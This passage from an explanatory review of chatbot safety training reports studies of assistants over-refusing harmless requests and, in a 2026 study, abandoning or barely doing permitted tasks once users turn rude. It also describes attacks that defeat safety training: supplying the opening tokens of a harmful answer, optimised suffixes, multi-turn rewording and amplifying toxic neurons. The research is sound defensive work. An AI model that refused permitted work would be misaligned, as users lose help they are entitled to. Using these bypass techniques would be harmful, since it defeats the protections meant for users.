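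The best results came after 10 to 20 of the 100 rounds of training. With more training, the model overfitted. Its replies depended less on the user's message and repeated patterns from its training data, notably the sentence "I'm not sure what you're talking about."

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed scoring system at OpenAI, where human feedback had caused problems. For example, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference can mean collecting the labels again.

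The developers instead broke their policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it apologises briefly, refuses clearly or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where *R*_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ_i is one of the estimated probabilities or a combination of several, and *w_i* is its weight. If "judges the user" has a weight of −2 and the grader is 90% sure that a reply does so, the reply loses 1.8 points. The developers set the weights using generated replies whose correct order they already knew.

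Some replies don't follow from the conversation, such as one that suggests talking about something else and asks whether the user likes pizza. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot to give that kind of reply in 2020, but by 2024 OpenAI was treating it as a fault.

Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 replies by hand to tune the grader, and used about 6,700 conversations for safety training. They contrast this with Sparrow, an earlier rule-based chatbot whose developers collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Using so little human-labelled data depends on having a capable grader. The smallest model they tried labelled 44% of statements correctly, and the largest 94%.

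The rule-based model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety. The two were about equally safe, but the human-feedback model refused harmless requests more often. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so a safety method can raise the combined score only a little. Hate speech was only one of four subjects tested, so these results are indirect evidence about toxicity.

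This system still uses safe examples. The developers set the scoring formula's weights using generated replies, including refusals written to match the policy. These refusals serve as examples of good replies, and the chatbot then learns from the scores.

### Leaving the model unchanged

A developer can also leave the chatbot's weights unchanged and use a two-stage system, in which a safety classifier checks messages and replies. This works even for a chatbot the developer can't retrain, and it can catch toxic replies that training failed to prevent. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are toxic and the classifier catches 80% of them, the share of replies that are toxic and reach the user falls to 1%.

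That calculation is optimistic if the chatbot has already had safety training, because the toxic replies it still gives may be the subtle ones that a classifier is most likely to miss. The problem is worse if the same classifier was used to select the chatbot's training examples, since the chatbot will have learned the classifier's mistakes.

Classifiers also need large sets of labelled conversations for training, with examples of every kind of behaviour the developer wants to catch, as Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*. A classifier can block a bad reply but can't write a better one, so the developer still needs a canned reply, a rewriter or another attempt by the chatbot.

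Meade and colleagues tried putting safe examples into the prompt instead. For each message, their program searches 42,000 ProsocialDialog conversations for similar ones and places ten of them before the current conversation. The chatbot then responds as people did to comparable remarks. A developer can deal with a new kind of provocation by adding a few conversations to the collection, without retraining the chatbot.

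They compared this with fine-tuning on safe replies from ProsocialDialog and SaFeRDialogues, mixed with ordinary chat. The model was the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta. The test messages came from DiaSafety, a dataset of messages that can provoke unsafe replies.

| Method | Safe, by a classifier that reads the context | Safe, by Perspective API | Fits the user's message |
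|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 57.8% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Ten safe conversations in the prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 94.5% | 73.5% |
| Director | 79.8% | 97.5% | 72.0% |

Perspective API rated the fine-tuned model as safer than the prompted one, while the other safety measure favoured prompting. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective API, which ignores context, mistakes objections to bigotry for bigotry. That may explain some of the difference, but the fine-tuned model had also learned from replies that object to bigotry, and it still scored better. The clearer advantage of prompting is that its replies still fitted the conversation, at least according to the model used to measure this.

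Human judges also compared a 30-billion-parameter OPT that had safe conversations in its prompt with BlenderBot 3, a model of the same size fine-tuned on SaFeRDialogues. On DiaSafety, they found OPT's replies more prosocial 62% of the time and BlenderBot 3's 11% of the time, and the rest were ties. However, the two started as different models, so the gap is not only due to the difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

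This method gives more reason to doubt fine-tuning than to doubt safe examples, since everything in the prompt is a reply that somebody wrote for a particular conversation. It also moves some of the computation from training to use, because the chatbot has to process ten extra conversations before every reply, even to a simple greeting.

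## Does the protection hold against attacks outside the training data?

A chatbot that no longer insults people in tests may have learned to reply safely in general, or only to be cautious with messages like those it was trained on. If it learned to reply safely in general, a few thousand examples could protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Otherwise, the developer will need new data for every new kind of attack.

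The evidence mostly suggests that the protection partly extends to attacks outside the training data. It usually weakens as attacks become less like the training examples, and further training can remove it quickly.

### BlenderBot under attack

Xu and colleagues kept 180 adversarial conversations out of training, 30 from attacks on each of six versions of BlenderBot. People judged the replies. The last column below counts only replies that the judges thought more than half of people would consider unsafe.

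| System (2020) | OK rate | Unsafe to most people |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Trained from scratch with non sequiturs | 68.3% | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuned on non sequiturs | 75.6% | 7.8% |
| Fine-tuned on non sequiturs, second classifier | 78.3% | 9.4% |
| BlenderBot with a 2019 classifier at run time | 78.2% | 8.4% |
| BlenderBot with a newer classifier at run time | 87.2% | 3.3% |
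| BlenderBot with a classifier trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 0.6% |

Fine-tuning on non sequiturs cut unsafe replies from 45.0% to 24.4%, a reduction of 46%. On Reddit contexts, the same model's flagged replies had fallen by 91%, which means much of that improvement didn't carry over.

Some of the gap may come from how the replies were scored. The Reddit figures include only toxicity that a 2019 classifier detected, and a version of it that reads earlier turns had an F1 score of just 48.3 on attacks against chatbots. Human judges probably noticed unsafe replies that the classifier would have missed.

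The model may also have been reacting partly to Reddit's writing style, and an attack on a chatbot can look a lot like polite chat. One worker asked whether the bot had a least favourite country, and BlenderBot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. Even the classifier trained on adversarial conversations let that answer through. Under attack, the model trained from scratch, which seemed to rely on Reddit's style the most, gave 20 of the worst replies, and BlenderBot gave 22.

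The newer run-time classifier also selected the training pairs for the fine-tuned model with a 75.6% OK rate, so its mistakes can't fully explain why that model did worse than the two-stage system. A run-time classifier checks the chatbot's finished reply, which gives it an advantage over the fine-tuned model, which has to detect the danger from the conversation alone.

The 94.4% figure probably overstates how safe the system is. Its classifier was trained on conversations from the same collection as the 180 used in the test. Xu and colleagues could train the classifier only after collecting the attacks, so none of the 180 conversations came from people looking for this system's weaknesses, whereas 60 were attacks on the two fine-tuned models. However, conversations between people and bots are closer to real use than the older tests were.

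The live attacks give a rough idea of how well the protection holds when attackers can adapt. Workers got unsafe replies from BlenderBot 29.4% of the time, from the fine-tuned model 19.3% of the time, and from BlenderBot with the newer run-time classifier 9.9% of the time. The fine-tuned version with the second classifier did slightly better than the other fine-tuned version on the fixed test but worse in live attacks, at 24.2%. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the bots by these figures because the workers' skill and experience varied during the collection.

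Modern safety classifiers can also score much higher on familiar tests than on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public test sets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, possibly because its training data had included some of the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on them, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's much larger fall.

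### Safety in the first few words

One explanation for weak protection is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing safety-trained chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the answers. The requests cover many kinds of harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about insults.

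The safety-trained Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for Google's base Gemma model from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal once it was started, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making that opening more likely.

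Qi and colleagues then measured how far the chat models' probabilities differed from the base models' at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. To see why this is a problem, split the probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* into two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*₁ is the first token and *h*_{>1} is the rest. If the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, training that cuts only the first to 0.001 makes the whole reply 500 times less likely. But once the first token is in place, the rest still has a probability of 0.2.

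The chat version of Llama 2 almost never answered a harmful request on its own, but when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

They attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening it could learn to recover from.

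Their first remedy was to write such examples artificially. Each one combines a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal *r*. The training loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 of these sets, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's original answers to them. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

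| Attack | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two rows are most relevant to the dispute because the new examples didn't imitate those attacks. Both attacks succeeded less often, so the model had learned something more general than how to recover from an interrupted answer. But the machine-optimised attack still worked almost one time in five, and some of the improvement may have come from training on more refusals.

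Training BlenderBot to reply with a non sequitur is probably shallow in the same sense. Once BlenderBot has written "Hey do you want to", the rest of the sentence is nearly certain, so training only has to change the first few words. BlenderBot seems likely to continue an insult that somebody else has started, but none of these studies tested this.

The order of training may also affect how far into a reply the protection extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. It also protected better against attackers who supplied the opening words of the reply.

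A model's internal state may indicate that a reply is harmful even while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal state there. That state distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly the further the reply had gone, but training hadn't reliably taught the model to use this information to stop.

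### What happens to toxic features

DPO includes the bad reply in its loss, so we might expect it to remove toxicity more thoroughly than imitation does. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a small version of GPT-2 to see what DPO had changed.

They first trained a simple classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal state, and it was 94% accurate. The classifier gave them a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to toxicity. They then looked for weights that push the internal state in that direction. Each layer has many small units, called neurons, that can each add a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal state, and some of these patterns make swear words and insults more likely.

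Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 preference pairs, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia. After DPO, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provoking prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its toxic patterns had barely changed. Small adjustments throughout the network had shifted the internal state so that it activated those patterns less often. The researchers describe this as bypassing the patterns instead of removing them.

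The researchers confirmed that the features still worked by making seven of them easier to activate, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This requires access to the model's weights, so an ordinary user couldn't do it by typing a message. They suggested that developers could eliminate the toxic features or add layers to suppress them, but left both for later work.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that changes in toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 and three newer models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they set only the toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small changes spread across many neurons, including some that push away from toxicity. When the researchers copied the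 changes in four broad groups of neurons, toxicity fell further than with DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two.

Their own remedy edits these activity levels while the model runs, without fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1, one setting reduced the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.183, while DPO reduced it to 0.241. But the edited model's text overlapped less with human text than the DPO model's did, with an F1 of 0.193 compared with 0.221.

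The correction changes the account of where DPO acts, but it supports the view that the model keeps most of what it knew before. Yang and colleagues also found that the weights hardly changed. These findings don't settle whether the protection generalises, because a bypass that works for every input would be as effective as removal for anyone using the chatbot normally. In both studies, DPO training on prompts from Wikipedia made the models much less toxic on prompts chosen to provoke extreme replies. This is good evidence of generalisation, although nobody had written those prompts to defeat the trained models.

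### Losing protection through later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chatbot again to teach it a particular job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even ordinary, harmless data could weaken the chatbot's safety training, though less than harmful data did.

Qi and colleagues measured this on three everyday tasks. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

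| Harmless task | Llama 2 | Llama 2, protected | Gemma | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Solving maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The damage depended heavily on the model and the task, and Gemma was hardly affected. In the protected versions, the researchers used a different training loss that discourages large changes to the first five tokens of a reply. It multiplies the usual training signal at position *t* by

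$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here π_aligned is the original safety-trained model, π_θ is the model in training, and β_t sets the strength of the protection. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as π_θ makes a token more likely than π_aligned did. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the training signal falls to about 2% of its usual strength when β_t is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens. It falls only to about 89% when β_t is 0.1, the value for later tokens.

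The protected loss also worked when the fine-tuning data was openly harmful. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 88.9% of harmful requests under the ordinary loss and 4.6% under the protected one. Its maths score was lower with the protection, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%, but its scores on the other two tasks fell very little. The method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the model from using the ordinary loss.

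*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results than earlier work. Training on 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of unsafe answers from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples and those whose training signal conflicted little with safety did comparable damage, although earlier researchers had blamed unusual examples with high conflict.

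Guo and colleagues traced the change through the network's layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's tendency to refuse still grew in the middle and later layers, but its tendency to comply grew sooner and ended up stronger. The model could evidently still recognize harmful requests, because starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without retraining, and a few safety examples restored the refusals.

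They also tried limiting the damage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and with ASAM, a training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Both helped when the new dataset was small, but the protection weakened as the dataset grew.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations besides shallow training, including that models tend to drift back towards what they learned from their much larger original dataset. Whatever the cause, a developer who fine-tunes a safe chatbot should test its safety again afterwards, even if every new example is harmless.

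### New attacks on newer models

In *CHASE* (2026), researchers trained a model to resist attacks produced by their own attacking program, then tested it on five other attack methods. The average harmfulness score of its replies fell by 43.2%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to recognise common features of attacks instead of memorising particular ones. That seems fair, since the five methods work differently, but the average score was still more than half of what it had been before training.

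The protection was weakest where the attacks differed most from the training data. The training attacks were all single messages, and the improvement was only 20% to 28% against a method that rewrites the request over several turns in response to each refusal. In one test, translated attacks became more successful, with the harmfulness score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. The model answered all 100 ordinary requests in a separate check, so it hadn't improved simply by refusing everything.

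Training on longer conversations may transfer better. *TRACE* trained models to follow how a user's intent develops over a conversation, and found that the protection also held against strong single-message attacks. Applying the same training to Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family, made all seven tested attacks less successful. This second result shows that the method works on more than one model, but not that a trained model can handle an unfamiliar attack.

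Both studies measured how often models helped with harmful requests, not how often they produced insults. The models in *TRACE* are also much smaller than the leading commercial assistants. A larger model might generalise better from the same examples, but it also faces more capable attackers.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

In a decisive experiment, researchers would fine-tune four copies of one chatbot. They would train one copy only on ordinary conversation, as a control, and the other three on canned replies, written safe replies and preference pairs respectively. Those three would get the same provoking contexts and the same amount of training.

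The researchers would leave entire kinds of attack out of the training data, because conversations held back at random would be too similar to those used for training. For example, they might train on single English messages about a few subjects, then test on long conversations, other languages and new subjects. New attackers would also spend equal time trying to provoke each copy of the chatbot, without knowing how it had been trained, so that every copy faced people who could adapt to it.

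Human judges would then score the replies in context. The researchers could measure how much of the protection transfers with

$$T = \frac{1 - u_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{new}}}{1 - u_{\text{seen}}/b_{\text{seen}}}$$

where *u* is the trained copy's rate of unsafe replies and *b* is the control's, on new and familiar kinds of attack. A value of 1 means that the training helps just as much against new attacks, and 0 means that it doesn't help against them at all. BlenderBot's figures give about 0.5, if Reddit contexts count as familiar and the 180 adversarial conversations as new. That is only a rough estimate, because a classifier scored one set of replies and people scored the other.

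The test would need to be much larger than 180 conversations, because reliably telling a 10% rate of unsafe replies from a 15% rate takes about 700 independent conversations per copy. The test should also include harmless messages that resemble attacks. Otherwise, a copy that changes the subject in response to any unfamiliar message would get an excellent score.

Finally, the researchers would fine-tune every copy on the same harmless task and repeat the attacks. If *T* stayed close to 1 for very unfamiliar attacks, and the protection persisted after the extra training, the chatbot would have learned a general disposition. If *T* fell towards zero as the attacks became less familiar, it would have learned to react only to the kinds of input in its training data.

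## What does safety training do to ordinary conversation?

A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a conversation becomes uncomfortable will seldom insult anyone, so it will do very well in a safety test. Developers who accept evasion argue that an awkward reply does less harm than a toxic one, and that most users will rarely see evasive replies. Critics answer that evasion fails people who raise a difficult subject for a good reason, and that a reply written to fit the conversation could be just as safe without dismissing them.

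### BlenderBot in polite conversation

Xu and colleagues had people chat normally with each version of BlenderBot. Crowdworkers then chose between a conversation with a safer version and one with the original. The table shows how often they chose the safer version, and how often that version changed the subject in those conversations.

| Safer version | Chosen over BlenderBot | Replies that changed the subject |
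|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, canned reply | 40% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned, non sequitur | 46% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned, non sequitur, second classifier | 49% | 0.5% |
| From scratch, non sequitur | 45% | 0.0% |
| Newer classifier at run time | 45% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial conversations, at run time | 47% | 0.3% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier at run time | 37% | 8.0% |
| Sensitive-topic and newer safety classifiers at run time | 50% | 8.0% |

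Only the canned-reply version and the version with the sensitive-topic classifier alone did significantly worse than BlenderBot. The fine-tuned non-sequitur model didn't change the subject in any of these conversations, so its 46 to 54 result is evidence that the training did little damage to its other replies. The result doesn't show whether people mind non sequiturs less than canned apologies, because the crowdworkers didn't see any.

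The canned-reply result is also hard to interpret. In ConvAI2's polite conversations, the canned-reply model used its apology in 1.2% of replies. At seven replies per conversation, about 8% of conversations would contain an apology. Even if every crowdworker rejected the model in those conversations and had no preference in the rest, it would still win 46% of the time. Its actual score was lower, so either the apology appeared more often in live chat, something else about the model put people off, or chance lowered the score.

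Chance could also account for the six-point gap between the canned reply and the non sequitur. If all the comparisons had roughly the same number of judgments, that number was probably between 100 and 380, because a 40 to 60 split was significant and a 45 to 55 split wasn't. A six-point gap isn't significant in samples of that size. Xu and colleagues' explanation, that a new topic is more interesting than a bland apology, is plausible, but their data support it only weakly.

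The versions in the last two rows of the table both changed the subject in 8.0% of replies, yet one lost clearly and the other tied. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. One of the results may be a fluke.

A smaller model shows more clearly how safety data can spoil ordinary conversation, and how developers can repair it. Xu and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model from scratch, replacing the replies in half of the flagged Reddit pairs with non sequiturs and discarding the other half. The model changed the subject so often that its F1 overlap with human replies in polite chat was 0.072, compared with 0.153 for a model without safety data. Fine-tuning on crowdworkers' ordinary conversations raised the overlap to 0.187 but undid most of the safety training, increasing the share of flagged replies on Reddit contexts from 0.05% to 13.2%. Adding enough non sequiturs to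 the fine-tuning data reduced that share to 0.2% and left the overlap almost unchanged at 0.186.

A social chatbot can learn to evade hostile messages without becoming noticeably worse at small talk. This supports using canned replies, but small talk is an easy test. Someone who mentions a bereavement or a racist colleague is much more likely to trigger a safety reply than someone chatting about their dog, and comparisons of polite conversations don't measure how much evasion harms people who raise such subjects.

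### How people react when a chatbot evades abuse

The studies of scripted replies to abusive users seem to disagree about avoidance. The researchers asked different people and measured different outcomes.

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) studied how bystanders judge chatbots' replies to abuse. They searched 600,000 conversations with US customers and found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexual. They condensed the abuse into 109 typical remarks, tried these on commercial assistants, research systems and adult chatbots, and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 crowdworkers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

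Polite refusals had the highest average rating, 0.480, followed by saying nothing at 0.445. Replies that avoided a direct answer ranked ninth of twelve, at 0.401. Flirting and insulting the user back ranked last, both at about 0.34. The differences are modest compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings within each category, which was nearly 0.2.

The rating for avoidance varied with what the user had said and with the rater's age. Avoidance ranked first after a sexual demand, at 0.483, but tenth after a question about gender or sexuality, at 0.376. Among the 190 raters in the demographic analysis, those aged 18 to 24 rated it 0.380 and those aged 35 to 44 rated it 0.442. A chatbot with one template for every kind of abuse will therefore seem evasive to some people when a direct answer would have been fine.

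In *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), Chin and colleagues assigned 98 participants to use insults, threats or swearing with three voice agents. One agent avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. Participants reported their guilt, anger and shame after talking to each agent. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent than with the other two, and they rated the avoidant agent as the least appropriate and least competent.

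Chin and colleagues chose these emotions because earlier research had linked them to reduced aggression, but they didn't measure whether anyone stopped being abusive. They had also asked participants to be abusive. Cercas Curry and Rieser had already objected to this in an earlier study by two of the same researchers, arguing that the real test is how genuine users behave.

In *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), Paranjape and colleagues counted how often Amazon customers who had been offensive to the team's Alexa Prize chatbot were offensive again in the same conversation. Li, Soylu and Manning repeated the experiment in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (2021), using almost identical scripts and 13,276 offensive conversations collected between May and August 2020.

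| Reply to the offensive remark | Offended again, first study | Offended again, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the subject | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoid it, using the person's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoid it and suggest a new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoid it, using the name, and suggest a new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Object and suggest a new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Empathise and suggest a new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |
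| Ask why the person said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Ask why, using the name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

These studies give no good evidence that avoiding the subject stops abuse better than empathy does. That claim comes from the first study, where the winning avoidant reply used the person's name and the empathetic one never did. When neither reply used a name and both suggested a new topic, empathy beat avoidance by 12 points. In the follow-up the gap was about three points, and Li and colleagues say they would need more data to be sure of it.

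The follow-up points to a different factor, whether the chatbot suggests a new topic. Doing so halved the rate of further abuse. After a bare "I'd rather not talk about that", which gives the user nothing else to respond to, people who offended again did so almost immediately, and the few who didn't usually left after about one more turn. When the chatbot suggested a topic, those who stopped being offensive kept talking for about 13 more turns.

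The first study found no benefit from suggesting a topic, which is hard to reconcile with the follow-up, where the rates for replies with a new topic mostly fell. The follow-up started its scripts only after overtly offensive remarks and used a broader detector to count later ones. These differences might explain why some of its rates are so high, but they don't explain the fall. The follow-up's estimates deserve more weight because they are considerably more precise, though a third experiment would help.

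The evidence that using a name helps is weaker, because the chatbot could use a name only if the person had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be easier to calm down anyway.

Much of the disagreement about avoidance arises because studies use the word for different kinds of reply. The avoidant agent in Chin and colleagues' research pretended not to have heard. Cercas Curry and Rieser used the term for vague answers such as "I'm still figuring that out." The Alexa chatbot said it would rather not talk about the subject, which Cercas Curry and Rieser would probably have called a polite refusal, their highest-rated category. Even its empathetic reply was partly a refusal, because it apologised for being unable to discuss the subject. People may accept a chatbot that openly declines to discuss a subject even if they dislike one that pretends not to understand.

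The follow-up suggests that BlenderBot's non sequitur would be better at ending abuse than its canned apology, because only the non sequitur offers a new topic. Nobody tested either response for this, and people may behave differently with a voice assistant than with BlenderBot.

The follow-up also weakens the case for evasion, because objecting doesn't seem to provoke more abuse. When Alexa told users that their remark was inappropriate and then moved on, further abuse followed 47.1% of the time, almost the same as when it moved on without comment. Alexa has a female voice by default, and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, so Li and colleagues worry that saying nothing might teach users that such remarks have no consequences.

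### Do users stay with a safer chatbot?

People paid to choose between two transcripts may want different things from people who use a chatbot for fun. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a chat app, studied real users in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023). They assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of a 6-billion-parameter model and compared how many in each group returned after 30 days.

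The table's safety score is a classifier's average estimate that a reply was safe, over 10,000 replies per model. The last column gives the increase in returning users relative to the first model.

| Model | Safety score | Increase in retention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | baseline |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | 13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, safe ones only | 70.2% | 20.6% |
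| Then trained on all users' edits | 45.7% | 27.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with moderation at run time | 62.2% | 34.5% |

In the first three rows, safer models look more popular, but each model had also received more training than the one before. The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to fine-tuning on safe examples. Both models started from the second model and were trained on replies that users had rewritten. The model trained on all the edits kept about 6% more users than the one trained only on safe edits, although its replies were much less safe.

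Adding moderation to that model increased retention by about 5%. This is the study's best evidence that users don't mind safety, because the model was the same with and without moderation. It also suggests that filtering the training data removed edits that users liked for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

Lu and colleagues conclude that retention is highest at a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2%, but five models trained on different data can't establish that. The paper reports neither the number of users in each group nor any margin of error, so a difference of 5% or 6% might be noise. Retention also benefits a company that sells a chat app, but it may not benefit users, who can keep returning to a chatbot that isn't good for them.

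### Over-refusal in general assistants

People who use an assistant for work have less patience for a change of subject, because they came with a task. For them, evasion usually means over-refusal. Researchers measure it by giving the model harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting how many it turns down. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one such test, XSTest.

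A developer has to read the score alongside the refusal rate for truly harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would never over-refuse. The score also exaggerates how often ordinary users meet the problem. If a share *a* of harmless messages look alarming, the share of all harmless messages that the model refuses is

$$f = a\,o_{\text{alarming}} + (1-a)\,o_{\text{plain}}$$

where the two *o* terms are the refusal rates for alarming-looking and plain messages. Suppose that 2% of harmless messages look alarming, and that the model refuses 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then refuses about 0.7% of harmless messages overall. An average user would hardly notice. A nurse asking about overdoses or a moderator asking what a slur means would notice constantly.

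Experiments by Kim and Kim and by Kim and Lee showed that fixed refusal sentences and preference training can both make a model more evasive. To counter this, developers can add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, so that the model learns which requests don't call for caution.

A model trained to either comply or refuse must infer the user's intent. The same question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could come from someone trying to prevent an accident or someone trying to cause one. OpenAI's safe-completions approach, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, instead trains the model to give the most useful answer that is safe whoever is asking. It can explain which products to keep apart and leave out anything that would help someone produce a poisonous gas.

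Yuan and colleagues reported that this training made models safer on requests with both good and bad uses, made the remaining failures less serious, and made the models more helpful. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the tests concerned dangerous information more than insults. The principle still carries over fairly well to toxicity, because a chatbot can explain why a stereotype is false without first deciding whether the person who repeated it is a bigot.

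### When a user becomes abusive during a harmless task

In July 2026, Guey and colleagues tested how eight assistants responded when a user with a harmless request became insulting. Each assistant had 48 conversations of five turns, half in English and half in Chinese, about coding, facts, planning or writing. The user began politely, became frustrated, and then grew steadily more insulting without changing the task. Three other models labelled every reply, and people checked a large sample of the labels.

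Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the task without offering to resume it in 24 of its 48 final replies. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did.

But those last four behaved very differently. Claude Fable 5 said it was available in all 48 final replies, but only seven contained any work on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 also said this every time and did some work in eight. GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 and Grok 4.5 in 44. A test that counted only outright refusals would give all four a perfect score, although a user with a broken program would get further with GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5.

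The labels for ending the task agreed well with human judgments (F1 of 0.836). The labels for stepping back while leaving a way to return agreed less well (F1 of 0.64 to 0.68), so small differences on that measure aren't reliable. Guey and colleagues didn't judge whether the work was correct.

An assistant can set a limit and still help. It can object to an insult and fix the program in the same reply, just as the Alexa chatbot could object to a remark and then suggest a topic. Claude Fable 5 responded to the user's tone in 47 of its 48 final replies, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did and often just announced that it was leaving. If the assistant explains the problem, the user at least knows how to get its help back.

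The assistants seldom gave up early. None ended the task for good in the first three turns of any conversation, and only four of 384 fourth replies did so, compared with 62 of 384 final replies. This happened in one of 64 conversations where the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting, and in 11 of 96 abusive conversations about the same tasks. The two sets differed in more than the insults, but assistants seem unlikely to cut off people who are merely annoyed with them.

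## Should toxic data be removed, replaced or kept?

Data cleansing means finding toxic or mislabelled training examples and removing or correcting them. It is hard because the classifier used to find them misses some and flags harmless ones.

People can't check the classifier's work by hand at this scale. By the earlier estimate, the classifier that Xu and colleagues used would flag about 450 million of BlenderBot's 1.5 billion Reddit examples. Checking those at ten seconds each would take 1.25 million hours, or a year's work for more than 600 people. That would recover only the harmless examples flagged by mistake. Finding the toxic examples that the classifier missed would require reading the other billion.

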